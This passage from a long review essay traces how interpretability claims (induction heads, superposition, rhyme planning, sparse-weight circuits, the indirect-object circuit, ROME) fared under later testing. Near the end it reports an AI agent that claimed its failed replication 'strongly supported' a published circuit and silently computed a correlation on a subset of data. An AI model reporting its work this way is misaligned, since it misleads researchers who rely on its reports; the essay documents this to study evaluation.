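Later evidence on SAEs varied by task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described them as "pretty great" for suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, SAEs did worse than simpler methods such as linear probes and steering vectors. Someone who expected SAEs to be useful could have been right about exploration and wrong about detection, but a single yes-or-no question would allow only one answer for both.

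### The Manifold market, and markets on posts

The Manifold market used Casper's original ten items but counted all public work rather than a single paper. It would resolve yes if people accomplished at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, using a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet or better. Three had already happened, so researchers needed to achieve five of the remaining seven.

Casper's seven low probabilities would imply a chance of less than one in a thousand that a single paper would do five of those things, if the outcomes were independent. Traders had good reasons to give a higher probability, because any research group could contribute, groups had a whole year, and success on one item would make success on others more likely.

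The market resolved "no" on 2 June 2025. The creator said they presumed the eight accomplishments had not happened, and left a short time for anyone to argue otherwise. "No" was probably correct, but the creator didn't publish a verdict on each item, so the result is compatible with researchers having achieved anywhere from none to four of the remaining seven.

Each year, LessWrong users review older posts and choose about fifty that have held up over time. The site links some posts to Manifold markets, where traders can bet on whether a post will be chosen. For *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Nanda's team announced its change of strategy, the market price at one point implied a 45% chance.

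These markets provide a probability, a test and a date for posts whose authors gave none, and the review settles them even if nobody has retested the work. But the probabilities come from readers, not authors, and the test is whether LessWrong users still value a post. Users might choose a post that started a useful argument even if later research had overturned its main claim.

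## What became of claims that posts had graded or marked as preliminary?

Casper forecast what researchers would do, and a single paper settled his first ten forecasts within weeks. Claims about how networks work usually take longer to settle and have no agreed test or deadline. Researchers have since tested several tentative claims from posts and lab reports, and the results range from claims that held up to claims that were overturned. All of these claims were prominent, so the results don't show how often obscure ones fail.

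### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), published on Anthropic's interpretability site, grades the evidence for each of its claims separately. It is about attention heads, the components that let a language model use earlier text when predicting what comes next. An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier appearance of the current word and raises the probability of the word that followed it. If a text includes "The cat sat on the mat" and has just reached "The cat" again, an induction head makes "sat" more likely.

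Two heads in different layers produce this behavior. The first adds information about the previous word to each word's activations, so the activations for "sat" indicate that it came after "cat". The second, the induction head, uses that information to find "sat" and copy it.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models also match words that are similar but not identical, and that this looser matching accounts for most *in-context learning*, a model's ability to improve its predictions using the text in front of it, without changing its weights. They described their evidence as "preliminary and indirect".

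"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. Models with more than one layer acquired most of their in-context learning during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. Changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement to that time too.

In small models they could also ablate the heads and work out the mechanism from the weights. In large models they had to rely mainly on correlations. Their summary table shows the difference:

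| | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

MLPs are the layers that contain a model's neurons. The weakest cell in the table, at the bottom right, is the report's main hypothesis. The introduction describes the evidence as preliminary, but the table shows which part of the argument was weakest.

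In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran ablations on two models, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. They studied few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples and then a new case. In one task, the examples labelled a sequence of letters "Foo" if it repeated a pair, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if it was random.

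With ten examples, the smaller model got 91.3% of cases right. Accuracy fell to 59.7% when Crosbie and Shutova ablated the 1% of heads that behaved most like induction heads, but only to 85.9% when they ablated the same number of random heads. Ablating the top 3% of induction-like heads lowered accuracy to 51.5%, close to chance. When they kept the top 1% and blocked only those heads' attention to words that had followed similar words, accuracy fell to 65.3%, so most of the damage seems to come from losing the induction pattern itself.

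Olsson and colleagues claimed only medium support for the idea that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in fairly large models. The idea has held up, and there is now causal evidence for it.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) cast doubt on the claim that induction heads may account for the majority of in-context learning. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt's examples. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples, inserted a head's average activation from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

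Yin and Steinhardt first removed induction heads from 12 models, which reduced few-shot accuracy. But heads with high induction scores also tend to have high function vector scores. The researchers therefore ablated the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy a lot.

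Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two kinds of head, so heads that do both jobs may explain part of their result. The tasks also differed. Spotting a repeated pair of letters under a meaningless label probably depends more on matching and copying than Yin and Steinhardt's natural-language tasks do.

However, Olsson and colleagues did not define in-context learning as few-shot accuracy. They measured how much loss falls along a text, by comparing the 50th token (a word or word fragment) with the 500th:

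in-context learning = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

They chose this measure because it is more general, but acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviors. When Yin and Steinhardt applied it, the pattern reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function vector heads, though the gap was smaller in larger models.

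The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is best coded as narrowed, because few-shot learning is a large part of what most people mean by in-context learning. Someone who used Olsson and colleagues' own definition would code it as untested, because showing that induction heads matter more than one rival on that measure doesn't show that they account for more than half of the effect.

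The table was a useful guide for readers because the claim held up worst in large models, where its grade was lowest. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, by contrast, induction heads and function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot learning. Olsson and colleagues were also right to warn that a correlation might have another cause. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads and change during training. In-context learning could therefore improve as induction heads form, even if other heads are mostly responsible for it in the finished model.

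### "Zoom In" and superposition

The 2020 article "Zoom In", by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, made three claims about neural networks and called them all speculative. It claimed that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

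Researchers have since found features and circuits in many networks, so the first two claims held up at least in saying that these exist. It is much harder to test whether features are the basic units. Later work has narrowed the third claim. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in models from three families, but the heads' importance for few-shot learning varied with model size. They see this as a challenge to strong versions of the idea that different networks learn the same mechanisms.

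"Zoom In" also introduced superposition, which was not one of the three claims. In one circuit of the image classifier InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer shown. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues thought the network stored it there to save space. In 2022, Anthropic researchers developed the idea into the superposition hypothesis, using small artificial networks that stored more features than they had dimensions. Such experiments can show that networks can store features this way, but not how common this is in real models, so "hypothesis" was a fair label.

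In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the article's authors, withdrew its 2020 interpretation of the circuit. If the network were storing the car feature among the dog neurons, later neurons would have to read it back out, and Cammarata now says that none do. The outcome for this example is therefore overturned. It was the only such circuit the article showed, and Cammarata knows of no other published one. The article did not call this example speculative, and the claims it did call speculative have fared better.

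Cammarata's new essay also tests a prediction of the superposition hypothesis. If networks mix unrelated features because they run out of neurons, smaller networks should mix them more. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller networks instead covered broader categories. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

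Cammarata's evidence is less settled for language models. In audits of Qwen3-32B that the essay calls preliminary, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, roughly 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron that activates positively for one thing and negatively for another counts as two poles with one job each. The percentages also depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what counts as one job.

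By comparison, a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so the increase doesn't show how much networks have changed.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report about the essay, includes two criticisms. Christopher Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the most advanced models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

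Other researchers had already found reasons to return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do. They used this to trace circuits directly between neurons, without training a second network.

At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to the model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied which inputs activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author. It makes the word "John" more likely in both cases, which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

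Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely added two unrelated concepts at once and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. These results, from researchers at a different company using a different method, support Cammarata's view that many neurons only look muddled.

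A network can be hard to understand even if its neurons are clean. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that neurons are sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any one moment. In one mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, keeping just the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the active parts raised loss by only 2.9%.

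inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold, so someone tracing a computation would have far more to read in the larger model.

Finding that each neuron responds to only one thing would also not disprove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity means one neuron responds to unrelated things, and that superposition is only one possible cause. Every neuron in a transformer adds its output to a shared list of activations that has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so many of those outputs must overlap even if no neuron is polysemantic.

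The superposition hypothesis should count as narrowed for now, since most of the new results are only weeks old. Anthropic's small artificial networks still show that superposition can happen, but the best-known example from a real network no longer holds, and neurons that respond to several unrelated things are weaker evidence for superposition than researchers had thought.

### Planning rhymes

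In March 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before it starts writing the line. They had expected it to improvise. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break.

The researchers then suppressed those features and strengthened one for "green". This changed the last word of the line, but only when done at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, inserting a feature for a chosen word made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

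"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reported features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, which could mean either that the tool used to find them had missed some or that the model doesn't always plan. The paper also warned that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that the tool itself might have produced some of what the researchers saw.

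That tool was a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features can contribute to several later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings the researchers knew, that the transcoder could replace a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The resulting description predicted the right behavior but hid the intermediate steps. This is more reason to doubt diagrams of how a plan forms than to doubt the rhyme experiments, because changing the features did change what the model wrote.

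Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public transcoders in seven combinations. He split Anthropic's finding into three claims: the change works at only one position in the text, this position is the line break, and a plan for the rhyme is present there.

The first claim held up, since the change worked at a single position in all seven combinations. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word, where an improvising model would also choose that word. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations, where the inserted word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also usually had their largest effect at the last position, though it was much weaker. A graph with one sharp peak is therefore evidence of planning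 only if the peak is at the line break.

Jacopin found no evidence for the other two claims. When he changed features at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the inserted word was the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme stayed the same. He concluded that he had reproduced the shape of Anthropic's result but not its mechanism.

Jacopin's method could have missed a plan. Anthropic's researchers had found their features by tracing back from the word the model wrote, but no tools existed for doing this with the public transcoders on ordinary hardware, so he searched for features that directly promote rhyming words. Those might not be the features that represent a plan.

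He therefore ran another test that didn't depend on the transcoders. He took all the activations at the line break from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme and inserted them into the original. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the insertion, and the test could have detected an effect of about 1.4%. This makes it much less likely that the small models had a plan at the line break that his features did not capture.

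Jacopin calls his result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". He also cites a 2026 study in which Hanna and Ameisen did reproduce rhyme planning, on Qwen3 models, and argued that planning emerges as models get larger. The general claim that language models plan their rhymes should therefore count as narrowed. Outsiders have not tested the original claim about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because both the model and its transcoder are private.

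Anthropic's caveats did not warn that the result might fail in smaller models. The most useful limit on the claim was the named model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. After Jacopin's test, only readers who had taken the finding to be about language models in general would need to revise their view.

### OpenAI's sparse-weight circuits

A forum post can also test an earlier claim. In November 2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues) described language models that OpenAI had trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in these models has few connections, which should make circuits easier to follow.

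The researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do each of 20 simple tasks on Python code. They replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, a procedure called pruning. At the same level of performance, circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models.

In their abstract, Gao and colleagues say their circuits have "unprecedented" clarity and were validated "with considerable rigor", but they call their attempt to explain ordinary models with the same method preliminary. In the main text, they are "confident" about how one model predicts whether a single or double quotation mark closes a piece of text, and "reasonably confident" about how another counts nested brackets. Both statements apply only to the task inputs.

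Jacob Drori's LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) repeated the main experiment. Drori trained small models on children's stories and tested them on three language tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a narrower margin. The claim that sparse weights lead to smaller circuits mostly held up, and the circuits looked interpretable.

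Drori then asked whether the circuits were *faithful*, meaning that they worked the same way as the full model. In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task it had no reason to have learned, writing "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. A circuit of about 30 components did this with more than 95% accuracy. The task was harder than the real pronoun task, which needed about 10 components, but pruning had still produced a mechanism that the model probably never used.

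Some components also functioned differently in the circuits than in the full model. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned circuit. Another pronoun circuit spread its attention evenly over the sentence, while the full model attended mostly to the name.

The clearest failure involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun has to match the first name, but in the sentences Drori used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs produced circuits that reached the target performance. When both people had the same gender, many of those circuits were almost always wrong, while the full model was right 81% of the time.

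Gao and colleagues relied on pruning to show that their circuits reflect the model's own computations. Drori's results narrow that claim, because a small circuit can perform a task well without working the way the model does. But Drori set activity outside the circuit to zero instead of its average because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averaging might have given more faithful ones. One commenter was surprised that zeroing gave smaller circuits, having generally found the opposite.

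Drori also did not test the circuits for quotation marks and brackets, which Gao and colleagues had checked by hand with activation patching. No outsiders have tested those claims. The bracket circuit had already passed one test by Gao and colleagues. It averages over the preceding text, so long lists should dilute the signal, and the full model made mistakes on longer lists. The researchers' narrower claims about single circuits have therefore lasted better so far than the broad claim of rigor in the paper's abstract.

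Another commenter had seen similar problems with a different method and suspected that they also affected recent work on neurons. If researchers remove many parts of a network at once, the effects can cancel out, and the few parts that remain can seem to explain the behavior. The commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which parts outside the circuit to remove, so that a circuit would pass only if it worked under the worst choice. They had not checked whether the neuron results would hold up under this test. Tigges and colleagues also removed most of a model's neurons at once, so their results are worth checking the same way.

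### The LessWrong Review

None of these tests was scheduled. Cammarata went back to the car circuit six years after "Zoom In", and only because the work on neurons led there. Since 2019, the LessWrong forum's annual Review has given authors an occasion to look back. Each December, users consider posts from the previous calendar year. They nominate posts by voting, write reviews of the nominees, and vote again to choose the year's best.

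Authors can review their own posts later, after seeing what other researchers made of the work. Lewis Smith reviewed his post on the strong feature hypothesis and judged its title too cautious.

A self-review records a change of mind but doesn't itself test the claim. An author may become more confident because of new experiments, or just because colleagues have come to agree. Reviewers also don't have to compare the outcome with the post's original stated confidence, so a verdict such as "holds up pretty well" may refer to the argument, the evidence or the post's influence.

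The review also covers only forum posts that enough users remember and nominate, so a report on a company's own site may not be reviewed at all. Drori's post, from February 2026, will not be eligible until December 2027, and by then other researchers may have improved or abandoned the pruning method.

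## What became of claims in peer-reviewed interpretability papers?

Conference reviewers can challenge a claim before a paper appears, and most forum posts don't get that check. Four of the best-known interpretability papers went through review in 2022. One appeared at NeurIPS in 2022 and three at ICLR in 2023. Researchers have since tested the main claims of all four. Like the forum claims, these are famous cases and not a representative sample.

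### The indirect-object circuit

The language model GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven groups. The three main groups are duplicate token heads, which detect that "John" has appeared before, S-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from that name, and name mover heads, which copy the remaining name.

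To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it, replacing each head's activity with its average on similar sentences with three different names. They then measured how strongly the model still favored the right name over the wrong one. The full model's margin was 3.56 and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, so they reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, a property they called faithfulness.

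In the abstract, the researchers write that their tests support the explanation but "also point to remaining gaps in our understanding". In the introduction, they write more bluntly that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests". One of these tested completeness: if the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both with similar margins. The margins were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but differed by up to 3.09 when the researchers searched for the worst case. One reason to expect missing parts is that the model has backups. Removing all the name mover heads reduced the margin by only 5%, because other heads took over.

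Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that activation patching can mislead researchers who patch a single direction instead of a whole component. For example, suppose a network stores its input x as three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes its output by adding twice the second number to the third. The second number is always zero, so the output is always x, and the first number has no effect.

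We can run the network on 3 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two stored numbers equally. The stored numbers change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output changes from 3 to 5. The patch takes information from a number that the network ignores and sends it through one that the network never uses, which makes the direction seem to hold the input.

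Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They tried to make the model name the wrong person by patching in the position of the names from another sentence. A fall of more than 100% in the table means that, on average, the patched model favored the wrong name.

| What they patched | Fall in the model's margin |
|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% |
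| The same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| All activations after layer 8, at the last word | 123.6% |
| One direction in those activations | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that name mover heads ignore | 127.5% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, so the 46.7% for one direction within it was an illusion. Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that layer. The direction in the lower half of the table was genuine. The S-inhibition heads write to it, and it closely matches the direction that most affects where the name mover heads attend. This supports the original account of how the S-inhibition heads affect the name mover heads.

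The 87% turned out to depend heavily on how it was calculated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated it with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had defined the circuit by the connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. They considered this method the best match for the original hypothesis. Some other reasonable choices gave scores below 0%.

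Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. So an average of 87% can come from mixing prompts where the circuit does far too much with others where it does far too little.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) compared answers instead of margins. On new prompts, the published circuit gave the same answer as the full model 99% of the time. This is compatible with a lower score for the margin, because a circuit can favor the right name by less than the full model does.

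The claim that these heads are mainly responsible for the model's performance on the task has held up. Researchers still use the names of the groups, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 study of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The 87% figure should count as narrowed, because it holds for one way of running the test. Wang and colleagues warned that the circuit was incomplete and explained that setting activity to zero gave noisy results, but they did not report how much the 87% depended on such choices.

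### The modular-addition algorithm

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) has the strongest wording of the four: "We fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". The networks were small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 50 = 37.

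According to Nanda and colleagues, the network turns each number into an angle. It represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w is a multiple of 2π/113, and combines them to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). For each possible answer c, it then computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This is largest when c is the right answer. The network does the same for several values of w, called frequencies, and adds the results. The waves reinforce one another at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

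The most closely studied network relied on five frequencies. A weighted sum of cosines at those frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with this sum lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the idea to other mathematical operations, but two of its three authors, Chan and Nanda, had also worked on the original paper. Later studies are better evidence. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports the same kind of periodic features in transformers that add several numbers at once, but describes fully understanding how they do this as still challenging. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*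 (2026) describes the same trigonometric method in a very different kind of network, one that generates images.

Other networks solve modular addition differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). Networks without attention also used many more frequencies than one-layer transformers.

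The claim has held up for "these networks", the scope given in the abstract. It would count as narrowed if read as an account of how neural networks add in general. "Fully" slightly overstates the result even for the original network, since the formula leaves 5% of the variation in its outputs unexplained. Other researchers still use the word three years later. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, opens by calling the algorithm for modular addition "fully reverse-engineered".

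The workshop paper is about multiplication. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply used all the frequencies, but they had analyzed those networks with a tool suited to addition. When the modulus is prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number g. Since gⁱ times gʲ is gⁱ⁺ʲ, the network can multiply by adding the exponents. With a tool that takes this into account, only a few frequencies stand out, as they do for addition.

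### Othello-GPT's picture of the board

Researchers also looked for the wrong quantity in Othello-GPT. In the abstract of their ICLR paper, Kenneth Li and colleagues wrote that they had uncovered "evidence" of a nonlinear representation of the board. They relied on probes for black and white pieces, and the nonlinear probes made far fewer errors than the linear ones.

Nanda later found that the network tracks whether a piece is "mine" or "theirs", which explains the difference between the linear and nonlinear probes' error rates. To work out a piece's color, a probe has to combine that information with whose turn it is, which a nonlinear probe can learn to do and a linear one can't. The error rates were therefore correct, but they did not show that the network itself stored the board nonlinearly.

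The claim that Othello-GPT represents the board has held up, but the claim that the representation is nonlinear has been overturned. The word "evidence" applied equally to both, so readers could not use it to judge which claim to doubt. Nanda's post about his 20 hours of work was more useful for this, because he said he trusted the main result more than the details.

### Where GPT models store facts

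In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, presented at NeurIPS in 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find where a model recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the model. They then changed facts by editing one of these layers with a method called ROME, which makes a small change to a matrix of weights W:

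W′ = W + abᵀ.

ROME sets a and b so that the layer's output for "Eiffel Tower" leads the model to say, for example, "Rome". The edit is designed to change the model's other answers as little as possible.

Meng and colleagues wrote in the abstract that their results "confirm" an important role for these layers in storing facts, but only "suggest" that direct editing "may" be feasible.

A year later, Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME can change a fact even by editing layers where patching had not located it. They could not tell which layer would be best to edit from where the fact seemed to be stored.

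Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation based on their work on misleading directions. For a wide range of middle layers in GPT-2 XL, they found a change along one direction that had roughly the same effect as a ROME edit. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the edit stopped working, with every score below 0.001 on a scale where 1 means the model becomes certain of the false answer. ROME can therefore work by opening a path that the model does not normally use, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

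Makelov and colleagues also cite evidence that editing one fact in a model often fails to update other facts that follow from it. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still give other answers that assume it is in Paris.

Meng and colleagues' cautious claim that direct editing is feasible has held up, but their claim about storage should count as narrowed. Their patching results still suggest that the middle layers matter for recall, but a successful edit doesn't confirm it. They used a stronger verb for the storage claim than for the editing claim, although the storage claim has held up less well.

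### What reviewers changed, and what they could have caught

ICLR publishes its reviews, and NeurIPS publishes those of accepted papers, so readers can check whether anyone objected to "fully" or "confirm". Wang and colleagues posted a version with the failed completeness test in November 2022, about two months before ICLR announced its decisions, so they probably disclosed it without reviewers asking them to. The strongest words in the other three papers, "fully", "nonlinear" and "confirm", all remained in the published abstracts after review.

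Some of the problems were much easier to catch than others. A reviewer could have asked Wang and colleagues to repeat their test with other kinds of ablation, as Miller and colleagues did in 2024. The mistake about Othello-GPT was harder to see. The experiments were sound, and a reviewer who reran all the code would have got the same error rates, but the researchers hadn't thought to ask whose piece it was.

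### What running the code adds

Reviewers often lack the time to run a paper's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) introduces an AI evaluator to study what they miss. The evaluator reads a project's report, reruns its code and tries its findings on new models or data. The team tested it on 30 interpretability projects. Human researchers did ten of these, including ROME. An AI agent did the other twenty: ten replications of published work, including the indirect-object circuit and modular addition, and ten studies of open questions.

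Human experts found 87 problems in the 30 projects. The AI evaluator found 67 of them, plus 51 the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of its judgements, but agreement fell to about 45% when Bai and colleagues removed the code or the ability to run it. Without running anything, the evaluator gave too many projects failing marks. A report alone therefore gave it too little information, rather than making the work look better than it was.

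More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. This figure overstates the problem, because a project failed a check if the evaluator marked it down in any of three runs. One check was for redundant code, which has little to do with whether a result is right, and the evaluator and the experts usually disagreed on that check.

The clearest mismatch between words and evidence came from the agent's attempt to replicate the indirect-object circuit. The agent concluded that its replication "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The agent had recorded that figure itself, so the mismatch was visible without running the code. In another replication, about how a model completes acronyms, the evaluator found the problem only by repeating the experiment. The agent had calculated a correlation of 0.66 from the first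 20 examples without saying so, and the full set gave 0.72.

The agent had found a different and much worse circuit, so the −4.2% is not evidence against Wang and colleagues' result. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent wrote its conclusion from memory of the published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 recites the published circuit, including specific head numbers, but credits it to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. An agent's agreement with a famous paper is therefore weak evidence that the paper is right.

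Among the projects by human researchers, the evaluator found one with missing code for two experiments and another with a notebook file that would not open. These faults make a result harder to check, but they don't show that it is false. Bai and colleagues do not give separate results for ROME or modular addition, so we can learn little from their study about whether those claims hold up.

### Whether methods recover known mechanisms

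Researchers can also test a method by applying it to a mechanism they already understand. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests cross-layer transcoders this way. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should choose an ending greater than 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire's team found features for larger numbers, but the most influential one promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. The team could not tell whether the transcoder had distorted the mechanism or divided it into parts differently.

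Geng and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by including ten tasks on artificial models whose mechanisms were known in advance. They also included four tasks on ordinary language models with published circuits. They tested whether the usual faithfulness scores identified which of two same-size circuits did better on new prompts. A circuit did well if it gave the same answers as the full model, except on the task about when a war ended, where it only had to give a year later than the war's start.

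When comparing pairs of circuits that four automated methods had found in the ordinary models, the main score ranked the worse circuit higher 13.2% to 24.4% of the time, depending on the method. The average shortfall from choosing by score was no more than two percentage points on the new prompts. It could be much larger when the researchers replaced activity outside the circuit with zeros. On one artificial task, the score then picked the worse circuit in 71.7% of comparisons with the known mechanism, with an average shortfall of 61 points.

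Geng and colleagues think the score ranks some circuits wrongly because ablation changes the inputs a circuit receives. A circuit may score well because it handles those unusual inputs, even if it reproduces the model's behavior less well. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had consistently ranked wrongly and restored some of the full model's signals, which corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. They tried up to 50 combinations of signals per pair, so some corrections could have been luck, but each one also had to work on new prompts.

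The measure used to judge which circuit is better is also weak, because it covers only the circuit's answers. Drori's pronoun circuits reached their target performance while working differently from the full model.

Results for the four published circuits also varied widely. The indirect-object circuit matched the full model's answers 99% of the time, and the acronym circuit did so 87.67% of the time. The circuit for the war task gave a later year 99.67% of the time. The fourth circuit, for completing the documentation of Python functions, matched the full model's answers only 34% of the time. It came from a forum post and the other three came from conference papers, but one post is too little evidence to attribute the difference to peer review. The post had also tested whole attention heads, while Geng and colleagues kept only 24 connections.

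It can be hard to say whether two circuits are the same, even when both perform well. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained ordinary and weight-sparse versions of a transformer to predict the next step of simple proofs. The attention heads in the two versions' circuits overlapped heavily, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. The overlap between connections was sometimes close to chance. The two models could therefore seem to share a circuit or to have almost nothing in common, depending on a choice that authors often don't report.

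## Did the caveats on sparse autoencoders foresee the problems found later?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers presented the sparse autoencoder (SAE) in three formats. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* came first, as a forum post in December 2022. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) followed as a conference paper. Anthropic then published two long web reports. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a tiny language model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

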